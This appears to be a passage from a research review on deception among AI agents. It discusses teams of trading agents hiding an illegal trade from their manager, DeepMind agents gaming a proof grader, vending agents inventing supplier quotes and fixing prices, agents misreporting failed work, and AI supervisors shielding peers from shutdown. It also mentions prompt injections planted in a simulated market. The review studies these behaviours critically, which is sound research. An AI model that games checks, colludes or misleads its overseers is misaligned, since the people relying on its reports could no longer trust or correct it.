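| The agent writes it, first round | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
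| The agent writes it, second round | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% |

GPT-5's rate is 50 per cent because half of its assigned announcements were for the expensive dish, which it would have ordered anyway. Claude could choose its announcement, and in the first round it chose the more agreeable one. Both models faced the same payoffs and almost always ordered the same dish, so comparing only their rates would wrongly suggest large differences in honesty.

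The two studies of promises also disagree about whether models know they are breaking their promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* finds that most promise-breaking happens without any sign of awareness, while in *When Agents Lie* agents had planned more than 90 per cent of it in the games where it was most common. These findings can both be right, because a model that didn't write its promise has little reason to think about it, while agents in *When Agents Lie* write their own promises and have to plan them first. Even in that study, GPT had planned only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

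The studies' results conflict most in games where the players' interests largely coincide. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link, where everyone does best if all make the maximum effort. Llama 4 Maverick broke 72 per cent of its announcements in the first round of the same game and 10 per cent in the last. Many of the older models Taylor and Bergen tested sent false messages about as often in Stag Hunt as in Matching Pennies. A larger common interest evidently doesn't guarantee honesty, but the studies used different models, rules and numbers of rounds, so we can't tell which of these explains the conflicting results.

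None of these experiments includes a game in which both players always receive the same payoff and have something to gain. Taylor and Bergen's protocol could include one if both players received 20 points for matching and nothing for differing. The model, rules, wording and single message could stay as they are in Matching Pennies, and any false message would hurt its sender as much as its recipient.

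## Agents that cooperate to deceive an overseer

In theory, agents that share every goal have no motive to deceive each other, but they may still have reason to mislead the person they report to. A study of deception therefore has to specify both the payoffs among the agents and who is being deceived, such as a teammate, an opponent, a customer or an overseer.

### Adding the manager to the game

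Suppose three coding agents have found a fault in their software. They can fix it, report it without fixing it, or hide it. Their manager knows only what they report.

| Team's choice | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Report it unfixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hide it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Without the last column, this is a cooperative game. Adding the manager as a fourth player makes it mixed-motive, because everyone prefers fixing the fault to only reporting it, but hiding it is best for the agents and worst for the manager.

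A survey that classifies studies by how the agents relate to each other would count a team that hides a fault from its manager as cooperative. The team's deception would then seem to contradict the theory of cheap talk, even though the agents were honest with each other and misled only the manager.

The manager can make hiding a fault less attractive by checking the software. If a check finds a hidden fault with probability p, and a team that is caught gets 0, a team that hides a fault gets 3(1 − p) on average. This is more than the team gets for fixing the fault as long as p is below 1/3. If the agents can't fix it, they get more by hiding it than by reporting it as long as p is below 2/3.

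Any one agent could also tell the manager, but its payoff would then fall from 3 to 1. The manager would have to pay the informer a bonus of more than 2 to make telling worthwhile, and offering that bonus would mean the agents no longer had the same interests. Fully shared payoffs therefore remove an agent's incentive to expose the rest of the team.

The overseer may be another AI model. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research suggesting that an AI supervisor may misjudge another model if a poor review could get that model shut down. Some critics think the experiment's design may explain the result, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026).

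### Three traders and their manager

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams at a simulated investment firm, using a scenario from Scheurer and colleagues (2023). The firm badly needs a good quarter. Public analysis supports holding a certain stock, but a colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger, and trading on it would be illegal. The agent decides whether to buy the stock and then explains the decision to its manager, Amy. If it bought the stock and concealed the tip, Amy asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand.

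In the team version, three agents running on the same model divide the work. Maya gathers information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena makes the decision and reports it. Onyame and colleagues tested seven older open-weight models under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, with 14,000 runs for single agents and 14,000 for teams.

| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the stock (% of all runs) | 35.4 | 68.2 |
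| Concealed the tip in the report (% of runs with a purchase) | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Kept up the deception when asked (% of deceptive reports) | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Did all three (% of all runs) | 31.0 | 62.2 |

The last row is the product of the other three. If teams had bought as often as they did but concealed and persisted only at the single agents' rates, their figure would have been

0.682 × 0.908 × 0.965 ≈ 0.598.

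The paper's claim that coordination "amplifies strategic deception" is true of the overall deception rate, but about 29 points of the 31-percentage-point gap between single agents and teams come from teams making the illegal trade more often. Once a single agent has made the trade, it lies about it almost as often as a team does.

The experiment doesn't establish why teams buy more. Maya's job includes passing on private information, and Noah's is to turn it into a recommendation, so Elena may receive the illegal trade as a colleague's considered advice. The cause could be this division of labour rather than the presence of other agents. Giving one agent all three jobs in turn would help to separate these explanations. Free discussion doesn't seem to be necessary for teams to deceive more often than a single agent. When the firm faced closure if it failed, teams of Llama-3.1-8B agents deceived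 Amy persistently in 85 per cent of runs where each agent handed its work to the next, and in 78 per cent where all three could discuss the decision, compared with 24 per cent for a single agent.

One of the four sets of instructions encourages agents to lie and break laws for profit, so those runs are weak evidence of unprompted deception. Another set requires them to be honest and obey the law. Under those instructions, the rate of persistent deception was 7 per cent for single agents and 37 per cent for teams, rising to 9 and 80 per cent when the firm also faced closure and the agents possible deletion. This is the study's strongest evidence that working in a team can weaken the effect of an instruction to behave well. But the effect of teamwork varies greatly between models. Llama-3.3-70B's rate across all conditions rose from 23.5 per cent alone to 75.8 per cent in a team, while Gemma-3-12B's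 rose only from 44.2 to 46.9 per cent.

A language model judged the purchases, reports and answers. It counted every purchase of the stock as misconduct, so an agent that bought for some other reason could be marked as deceptive for not mentioning the tip. This is probably rare, because the public advice was to hold. A human annotator agreed with the judge on every decision in a sample of 700 runs, but used the same criteria, so the agreement shows only that the judge applied them consistently.

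### Training the traders to be honest

Onyame and colleagues then tried to reduce the deception with training that had nothing to do with trading. In the first stage, the models learned from 10,000 examples of honest answers, in which an assistant discloses a harmful goal or admits that it lied earlier. In the second, each model wrote its own answers to about 9,800 further prompts. A teacher, the smallest tested model in the same family after its own honesty training, then evaluated these answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If P(v) is the probability that the model gives to a possible next token v, and Q(v) is the teacher's, training reduces

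Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the next token can only begin a denial or an admission. If the model gives the denial a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the sum is about 1.36. It falls to zero once the model's probabilities match the teacher's.

| Persistent deception (% of all runs) | Before training | After the first stage | After both stages |
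|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 31 | 16 | 6 |
| Teams | 62 | 30 | 15 |
| Teams facing closure | 87 | 51 | 28 |
| Teams facing closure, told to be honest | 80 | 12 | 3 |

The abstract reports the fall from 80 to 3 per cent shown in the last row. That result depends heavily on the instruction to be honest. With any of the other three sets of instructions, 35 to 37 per cent of runs under the same threat still ended in persistent deception. Even in the last row, most of the improvement came from the first stage, ordinary training on examples.

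For teams of Llama-3.1-8B agents facing closure, nearly doubling the number of examples lowered the rate only from 28 to 26 per cent, whereas adding the teacher lowered it to 7 per cent. But for teams of DeepSeek-Llama-8B agents, the rate rose slightly after the second stage, from 10.8 to 11.7 per cent.

Part of the improvement came from teams making the illegal trade less often, rather than reporting it more honestly. After the first stage, they made the trade in 37 per cent of runs, down from 68 per cent. After both stages, teams still had two and a half times the rate of persistent deception of single agents, compared with twice the rate before training. The training examples were unrelated to trading, so the improvement did carry over to a new task, though Onyame and colleagues tested this on only one scenario.

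### One hundred mathematicians and a grader

The traders told to maximise profit were evaluated on the whole team's earnings, so none of them stood to gain by informing on the others. Google DeepMind ran a much larger group in which some agents informed on others. Its paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, appeared on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*.

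Clark (2026) describes the experiment in *Import AI 472*. DeepMind asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements, which ranged from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and study accepted proofs in a shared library. Under their instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit.

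After about an hour, when the group had solved 37 problems properly, one agent found a flaw in the automated grader. Within another 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 objected and 14 exploited it, nine without hesitation and five after first holding back. The other 62 never noticed it. Some of the agents that gave in to cheating also sent the organisers suggestions for fixing the grader, so the division between cheating and objecting is not entirely clean.

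Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, reports that DeepMind classes the cheating as specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a criterion without achieving its purpose. An agent that submitted a false proof was also misreporting, because it presented an unsolved problem as solved. These false reports were directed at the grader and, through it, the researchers. The same proofs also misled other agents, because the grader's approval put them in the library. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* recounts that one objector wrote to three colleagues that they had been unable to understand the proofs because the proofs contained no mathematics.

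DeepMind had told the agents to collaborate, but each problem closed permanently once someone submitted an accepted proof. Cheaters therefore took problems that honest agents could have solved, which made the relationship between the agents mixed-motive. This gave honest agents a selfish reason to complain, and some demanded that the organisers remove the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. The objections from 24 agents are thus only weak evidence that a team with fully shared payoffs would expose its own members.

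Self-interest can't explain all the objections, however, because an agent that knew about the flaw could have gained more by using it. One objector confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to exploit it, warned the others publicly and then quit. According to Clark, competition also led some honest agents to give up on genuine proofs after they repeatedly lost problems to cheaters. One agent saw that nobody had been punished and concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff.

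The objections didn't stop the cheating. Nobody was reading them during the run, and the agents couldn't remove a false proof or penalise whoever had submitted it. DeepMind recommends giving groups of agents monitored channels and graduated sanctions. The Next Web adds that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the agents' ability to audit one another. That argument is only partly convincing. The first cheater needed no help, but many of the others learned the method from the library, so a group without a library might have had fewer cheats as well as fewer objectors. The Next Web also reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke, but the shares of cheats and objectors given here come from one run.

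### Agreement or separate lies

If three agents give their manager the same false account, they may have agreed on it or each arrived at it independently. Separating them would prevent an agreement but would not stop a lie that each would have told anyway.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for the research institute METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Motwani and colleagues had already studied covert communication between AI agents in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024). Gu and colleagues, however, saw little covert coordination in their games.

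Agents in the trading study agreed on some of their lies, but other lies needed no agreement. In two published transcripts, the agents respond to Amy's question by privately settling on a false account and then giving her matching answers. Onyame and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Their figure of 62.2 per cent is the share of runs in which the team deceived Amy to the end, whether or not its members had agreed to. Single agents, which had nobody to agree with, kept up the deception 96.5 per cent of the time. Agreement therefore can't have made much difference, on average, to whether Amy learned the truth.

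Matching accounts are also weak evidence of agreement when the agents are copies of one model. Suppose that a model questioned alone gives one false explanation 70 per cent of the time, another 20 per cent and a third 10 per cent. Three copies questioned separately would all give the same explanation with probability

0.7³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³ ≈ 0.35.

If three explanations were equally likely, the probability would be only 0.11. Experimenters therefore have to measure how often separate copies match before they can infer anything from a match.

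The most direct test would restart each run when Amy asks her question, once with the private discussion and once without it. The trade, the report and everything the agents had already read would be the same in both versions, so only the discussion could explain a difference between them.

| Test | If the agents agreed on an account | If each arrived at it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the private discussion | Fewer false or matching answers | Little change |
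| Alter a minor detail in one agent's proposal | The others repeat the altered detail | The others' answers don't follow it |
| Use a different model for each agent | Accounts still match | Accounts match less often |
| Check the order of messages | The account appears in the discussion before anyone gives it to the manager | No earlier proposal |

Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model to test because it leaves some room for agreement between agents to have an effect. It kept up an initial deception 87.5 per cent of the time alone and 99.4 per cent of the time in a team. If one member's admission is enough to expose the team, three agents deciding separately at the single agent's rate would keep up the deception 0.875³ ≈ 67 per cent of the time. The team's higher rate would then mean that its members' answers were not independent. But the members had all seen the same trade and report, which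 could have made their answers alike without any agreement.

*Colosseum* (2026) proposes a way to audit groups that are supposed to maximise a known objective, F. It defines collusion as some members coordinating to steer the group away from that objective while still taking part in the task. One measure of the damage is regret, the gap between the best possible result x* and the actual result x:

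regret = F(x*) − F(x).

In the example of the coding agents, if F is the manager's payoff, hiding the fault causes a regret of 3. But an incompetent team would also cause regret. *Colosseum* therefore assumes that colluders pursue a second, hidden objective, so an auditor can look for results that are bad for F but good for the suspected members. Hiding the fault fits this pattern, since it raises each agent's payoff from 2 to 3. The pattern doesn't prove coordination, because agents with the same private incentive could each have decided independently to hide the fault.

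The DeepMind agents' behavior falls between agreement and independent misreporting. An agent that copied a false proof from the library was influenced by whoever had submitted it, but the two need not have agreed on anything. The run's logs could help separate these cases. An agent that used the flaw before opening any false proof or receiving a message about it must have found it alone, while one that used it only afterwards had probably learned it from others. Only the messages could provide evidence of an actual agreement, for example if two agents planned together which false proofs each would submit.

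## Misreporting in settings that resemble deployment

The trading firm and DeepMind's group of mathematicians resemble workplaces more than Werewolf does, but neither is much like the work companies now give to agents, such as answering customers, ordering stock or preparing software for release. It is more useful to ask which features of an actual deployment a test has than whether it is "realistic". That word is too vague, since a test can combine a lifelike task with an opponent nobody would meet in business.

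### What a deployment looks like

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as in an internal pipeline for processing claims. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents on a shared platform or marketplace with agreed rules. In open environments, agents deal with unknown counterparties over the public internet, with no central authority.

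These tiers also suggest where agents have reasons to deceive each other, although this is an inference from the agents' payoffs. A company that controls all its agents can give them a shared goal and check any report against its own logs. Agents from different companies have partly conflicting interests, so they may have more to gain from false statements, and those statements may be harder to detect because neither company can normally read the other's records.

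Six features make it possible to compare tests with deployments like these.

| Feature | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Companies already pay people or use agents to do it |
| Real tools | The agent's actions run actual software or move actual goods and money |
| Business instructions | The prompt describes a job and a commercial objective |
| Outside counterparts | The agent deals with parties that answer to somebody else |
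| No stated game | The prompt has no players, points or winning condition |
| Lasting consequences | What the agent does now affects what happens to it or others later |

An agent can gain by misleading outside counterparts, but it has a reason not to if doing so has lasting consequences. The bidding experiment in *Evolving Deception* had simulated counterparts but no lasting consequences.

### A market with planted lies

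Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent competing businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searches for restaurants, questions their agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's gain is

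V × F − P,

where V is twice the average price of the requested items, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price.

Suppose the flautas cost $11 on average and one restaurant charges $10. The customer gains 22 − 10 = $12 if the restaurant has live music, and loses $10 if it doesn't. The restaurant receives $10 either way, so its agent has a reason to claim live music falsely. The market has no refunds or reviews, and the agents don't learn from earlier purchases, so the restaurant would lose nothing by lying.

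Bansal and colleagues wrote false claims into some businesses' descriptions themselves and measured how many payments those businesses received. The experiment therefore did not measure whether service agents tell such lies. One restaurant claimed to be listed in the Michelin Guide, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and another warned of food poisoning at its rivals. Some descriptions also contained prompt injections, which are commands to the reading agent disguised as system instructions.

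Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, and the dishonest businesses typically got less than one of three possible payments. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injections often diverted all their payments, and false credentials and popularity claims also worked on the two small models.

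Researchers wrote the lies in Magentic Marketplace, much as they might plant a saboteur in a team. The paper therefore provides evidence on how often those lies succeed, but not on how often agents attempt to lie.

Every model also favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and almost never chose the third. This makes it doubtful that competition between businesses would limit the damage from lies, because a buyer that accepts the first offer has little chance to notice that a rival's honest offer contradicts it.

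With little extra work, researchers could also use the market to measure how often service agents lie without being told to. Each business has a record of its amenities, such as on-site parking, and the assistants ask about them. Comparing the service agents' answers with these records would give the rate of false answers to direct questions.

### Competing vending machines

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent's duties include managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They compete for customers but could all gain from higher prices, so their relationship is mixed-motive. Each agent's relationship with its suppliers is also mixed-motive.

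In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported price-fixing by that model but no deception, which the company had seen in earlier Claude models. The following month, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* again reported deceptive negotiation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* relays the company's findings on Opus 5, and its findings on three other models are in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

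| Model | Towards suppliers | Towards rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No deception found | Joined price cartels, but less than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claimed that another distributor had quoted less | Proposed price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented competitors' quotes | Joined pricing truces and broke 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms | No collusion |
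| GPT-6 Sol | Kept goods it had not paid for | No collusion |
| Grok 4.7 | Hid duplicate shipments | No collusion |

Nobody told these agents to deceive, and running a shop doesn't require it. The invented quotes are the clearest cases of deception because they are false, the agent can see that it never received them, and their only apparent purpose is to make the supplier lower its price.

Grok's silence about duplicate shipments is a case of deception by omission. A supplier that sends 40 cans twice by mistake believes it sent them once, and the agent's silence maintains that belief. Grok had also made hiding such shipments a written policy, so it did not simply forget to report them. Shi's settlement agents also planned to withhold information, but it was often unclear whether their silence misled anybody, whereas the supplier's false belief is easy to identify here. GPT-6 Sol's conduct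 is harder to classify, because keeping goods without paying for them is deceptive only if the supplier believes that it has been paid or that the goods never arrived.

The broken truces resemble broken promises in Diplomacy. Opus 5 broke 11, GPT two and Kimi one, but a model that joins more truces has more opportunities to break them. The counts also don't distinguish promises that were false when made from plans that changed later.

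It is equally unclear whether lying raised profits. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 over four Arena games, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7, but all three deceived suppliers, so these averages don't compare honest models with dishonest ones. Andon Labs describes Opus 4.8 as better aligned but worse at the task, but one comparison can't show that its honesty lowered its profits. An experimenter could test this by having the simulated suppliers ignore all claims about competing quotes and measuring how much less the same model earns.

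The table lists deception that Andon Labs noticed, without a count of how many opportunities the agents had to deceive. The original benchmark was not designed to study misconduct, according to an account of a talk by the company's Petersson, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). Runs with Opus 4.6 had drawn the team's attention to how agents earned their money. The closest figure to a rate comes from other business simulations, in which Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. But cartel members cooperate at their customers' expense and need not deceive one another.

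Every message in the simulation is available, so a program could calculate a rate of lying to suppliers by checking, for each claim about a competing quote, whether the agent had received one. The denominator would be the number of negotiations.

### Actual shops and a software maintainer

Some agents have run real shops. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 operate a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was told to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI and related companies. One or more agents chose each machine's stock, prices and suppliers, and took customers' requests over Slack.

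These shops are deployments, though small and closely watched ones. Their customers are people, so a false statement to a customer is not deception between agents. Anthropic's Project Deal is better suited to studying such deception, because its agents made real trades with one another.

An agent can also reach people outside a test without anybody intending it. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer. Someone who believes that several independent people want the same change may give in to pressure they would resist from one person. An AI agent that handles a maintainer's messages could make the same mistake, but this is a single case and its target was human.

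### How single agents report on failed work

Two benchmarks from October 2026 report rates, which the shop studies do not. Both test one model at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about deception between agents.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks from 28 professional fields, including clinical medicine, aviation safety and financial compliance. Each pair consists of a neutral and an induced version with the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version contains only routine requirements, while the induced version adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive unnoticed, or a conflict between goals. In a typical task, a tool returns a message that the requested file doesn't exist, and the agent has to report on the download. Claude Fable 5 judged whether each agent had misrepresented the situation.

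The table gives the percentage of tasks judged deceptive for five of the models and the average for all nine. Each cell lists the neutral rate first.

| Model | Reporting on tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2, 36.8 | 1.6, 31.7 | 1.5, 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3, 36.0 | 20.4, 64.4 | 58.3, 83.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0, 54.8 | 4.9, 40.1 | 3.1, 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8, 80.6 | 4.3, 21.9 | 21.7, 99.5 |
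| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9, 27.1 | 2.2, 10.7 | 33.1, 94.0 |
| Average of nine models | 9.8, 51.3 | 9.7, 37.3 | 31.3, 87.0 |

Inducements raised the rate of misreporting for every model in every type of task. Because the pairs differ only in the inducement, this is strong evidence that circumstances affect how models report on their work. A low rate without inducements can be misleading. Grok 4.5's rate in long tasks rose from 3 per cent to almost 100 when inducements were added.

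Some inducements are close to instructions to report falsely. In one example of a conflict inducement, an agent must assess an insurance-style claim, but its department also requires it to preserve the original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that then hides contradictory evidence is partly following instructions. Incentives are a clearer test of unprompted deception because they reward success while leaving the agent free to report honestly. In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the highest rates of misreporting in eight of the nine models.

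Adding more inducements did not always increase deception. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 an incentive and then added pressure, conflict and opportunity in turn. Its rate of deception fell from 58.7 per cent with the incentive alone to 19.3 per cent with all four, while refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 per cent. They suggest that heavy-handed manipulation triggers the model's safeguards. If so, tests that combine many inducements could underestimate misreporting in ordinary work, where the incentive may be a single sentence. But they tested only one model and one order of inducements.

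Error is also hardest to rule out in the long tasks. Agents must revise earlier records as they receive corrections, and one that forgets a correction may repeat an outdated claim in good faith. Xu and colleagues made sure the relevant evidence could reach the agent, but this doesn't establish that the agent took it into account. The judge applied the criteria much as people would, agreeing with volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled cases. But the volunteers were assessing the same behaviour and had no better access to what the agent believed. "Misreporting" is therefore the safer word for the 31 per cent average under neutral conditions.

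Xu and colleagues also compare professional fields. Induced rates exceeded 70 per cent in medicine, law and finance but were only 37.2 per cent in software engineering. The software rate is almost exactly the average for the coding tasks, so the software category probably consists of those tasks, whereas the other fields contain different types of work. The rate may be lower because tests expose false claims about code, but the comparison can't show whether a model would report more honestly on software than on medicine if the task were otherwise the same.

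### From one agent to a team

In a team of agents, a false report may go to another agent. A coordinating agent often divides a job among subagents and combines their results without seeing how they got them. If it passes on their claims unchecked, as Opus 5 sometimes does, it can spread a false report without making anything up.

DecepEval's tool-use rates allow a rough estimate of how often this could happen. Suppose that 5 per cent of subtasks fail in a way that an agent could conceal, and that a fraction r of those failures lead to a false report. If ten subagents work independently, the chance that the coordinator receives at least one false report is

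1 − (1 − 0.05r)¹⁰.

This is about 5 per cent with the neutral rate of 9.8 per cent for r, and about 23 per cent with the induced rate of 51.3 per cent. The 5 per cent failure rate is invented, and subagents may write differently for a coordinator than for a human user. Still, the example shows that false reports can be fairly common in a team even if each member rarely makes one.

The calculation also shows why the coordinator's instructions matter. If the coordinator told subagents that it would replace those that fail, it would turn a shared task into one with private penalties, the kind of pressure DecepEval tests. A coordinator that reruns a random half of its subagents' work would catch about half of the false reports that rerunning can expose. It would also need to record whether each false report came from the subagent itself or from something it had read.

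### Requests that nobody can fulfil honestly

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on software work from requirements to maintenance. The models answer written requests and don't use tools, so the benchmark tests language models rather than agents. Half of the 720 prompts are in Chinese and half are in English.

Liu and colleagues use "passive deception" for a form of assigned deception in which the user openly asks for help misleading somebody else, for instance with a report that a failed deployment succeeded. Models helped 64.3 per cent of the time without any reward or pressure. This matters for teams because a dishonest agent could ask another to write the false report, but the benchmark doesn't show that any agent would do so.

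Active deception is closer to unprompted misreporting. The user demands something impossible, and the model counts as deceptive if it recognises the problem in its stated reasoning but presents the demand as achievable. Rates averaged 49.9 per cent and ranged from 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 90.8 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Under pressure, the average rose to 68.5 per cent and GPT-5.5's rate to 55 per cent.

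In one subtle case of misleading framing, a user with three days, 20 test accounts and 50 test records asked GPT-5.5 for proof that a system had no defects. Without pressure, GPT-5.5 replied that tests can't prove this. Under pressure, it took "zero-defect launch" to mean only that the planned tests had left no release-blocking fault unresolved, and concluded that the system qualified. The statement is true by that definition, but a hurried reader could take it for the proof the user had requested.

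Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, propose a way to score such answers. Their method divides the background information into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3 by importance. It then gives each fact four scores from 0 to 1, for how far the answer omits, falsifies, avoids or obscures it. A fact's overall score is the average of the four, and the answer's score is the weighted average over all the facts.

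Averaging makes plain omission look mild. Take the agent that ran 10 of 40 tests and reports only that those 10 passed. Suppose the 30 skipped tests have weight 3 and the 10 passed tests weight 2. If the answer omits the skipped tests but doesn't otherwise distort them, that fact scores 1/4, and the whole answer scores

(3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.15.

Cai and colleagues also tested using the highest of the four scores instead of their average. That would give 0.6 here, and it seems more appropriate when one omission is enough to mislead the reader.

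When Liu and colleagues added a reminder to be honest, with permission to refuse unreasonable requests, to the prompts of four models, active deception fell from 63.1 to 17.7 per cent and passive deception from 78.8 to 39.8 per cent. Some of the original deception may therefore reflect a belief that the user expects a positive answer, rather than a settled preference for misleading people.

### What each study includes

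| Setting | Ordinary task | Real tools | Business instructions | Outside counterparts | No stated game | Lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic Marketplace | Yes | No | Partly: customers' requests | Simulated businesses | Yes | No |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Yes | No | Yes | Rival agents, simulated suppliers | Partly: highest profit in a year | Within the simulated year |
| Office shops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly people | Yes | Yes |
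| DecepEval | Yes | Partly: code runs, other tools are simulated | Yes | No | Yes | Within long tasks |
| SWE-DeceptionBench | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

No study in the table combines real tools, agents that serve different organisations, lasting consequences and a measured rate of unprompted false statements. KnownLieBench, the customer-service test, measures this rate between two agents with different interests, but each case is a single conversation. Vending-Bench Arena covers longer relationships but reports only selected examples of deception rather than a rate.

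None of the studies in the table gives several cooperating agents a shared business task and checks what they tell one another. Researchers could do this in office shops run by more than one agent, by comparing the agents' messages with the stock and sales records. That would extend Shi's settlement experiment to work in which a false stock report leaves a real shelf empty.

### Anecdotes and rates

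One well-documented lie proves that an agent can deceive in a given setting. Andon Labs' examples do this for simulated shops. DecepEval cites a case from actual use, in which a user of the coding platform Replit reported that its agent had invented data and test results to hide failures. But companies and users publicise striking cases rather than routine accurate reports, so these examples don't show how often agents deceive.

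The absence of an anecdote is harder to interpret. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, but how reassuring this is depends on how many chances to deceive the model had. If it had n independent chances and reviewers would have noticed every lie, the highest rate compatible with finding none, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is 26 per cent for 10 chances and 1 per cent for 300. Reviewers who search millions of tokens will probably miss some lies, so the true limit would be higher.

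The number of cases in a benchmark is known, but researchers choose the cases. DeepSeek V4-Pro misreported in 4.3 per cent of DecepEval's neutral coding tasks and deceived in 74.2 per cent of SWE-DeceptionBench's neutral active tasks. Both figures come from software tasks without added pressure. The rates probably differ because every active prompt in SWE-DeceptionBench contains an impossible demand, whereas an agent can complete many of DecepEval's coding tasks honestly. Neither rate measures how often the model misleads people at work, which also depends on how often such situations occur.

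Opus 4.8 had rates of 3.3 and 0 per cent in Liu and colleagues' neutral tests, and Andon Labs found no deception by it in its shop. Because these tests are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that the shop result was just luck. Opus 5 invented quotes in the Arena and misreported in 9 to 58 per cent of DecepEval's neutral tasks, depending on the type. This doesn't establish that the newer model is less honest, because neither benchmark tested both models.

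## Building more realistic multi-agent tests

Researchers have less control over tests that more closely resemble real work, and the results are usually harder to interpret. In an office, agents pursue goals that nobody has quantified, and they pick up information from files and old messages.

*Trilemma* is set in a simulated company Slack workspace, where personal agents assign four employees to two tasks. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have told other colleagues in confidence that they won't work with Bob because of repeated harassment, but one of them has to. Alice's and Carol's agents can read those messages, and another agent keeps asking the two agents for their reasons. Of the 135 agents running on open-weight models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave a false or misleading reason, although nobody had told them to deceive.

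The experimenters wrote the old messages and calendars themselves, so they could check a claim about Alice's experience against what her agent had read. But they gave the agents no payoffs, so we can't calculate whether Alice's agent did better by inventing a reason, refusing to give one or accepting the task with Bob. A reason can also be true and still misleading, and then a judge has to decide whether it was the agent's actual reason. In one version, the experimenters made this easier by planting a meeting request that Alice's agent could use as an excuse to miss a meeting with Bob. The judge only had to check whether the agent cited the request. Agents didn't cite it when Alice had no objection to Bob.

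Designers need to control what each agent knows because this can change the results completely. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents chose among three rooms with food and one deadly room. An agent scored 2 points for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other agent, 0 for sharing it with more, and −1 for choosing the deadly room. Only one agent learned which room was deadly, and it deceived the others in 73 per cent of 392 games, under a broad definition of deception that includes keeping quiet.

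Casey and colleagues then told all the players that one of them had the information. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate dropped from 90 per cent to zero. But the number of games classed under false statements rose from 1 to 42, mostly because informed agents denied knowing anything. People who work together usually know who is responsible for which information, so a test that leaves out this knowledge could give a very misleading rate of deception.

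### One game in ten settings

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, tried to make a game more realistic without giving up its rules. They designed a hidden-role game and retold it in ten settings, from a fantasy quest to childcare and loan underwriting. Five players complete three missions, each of which works as follows:

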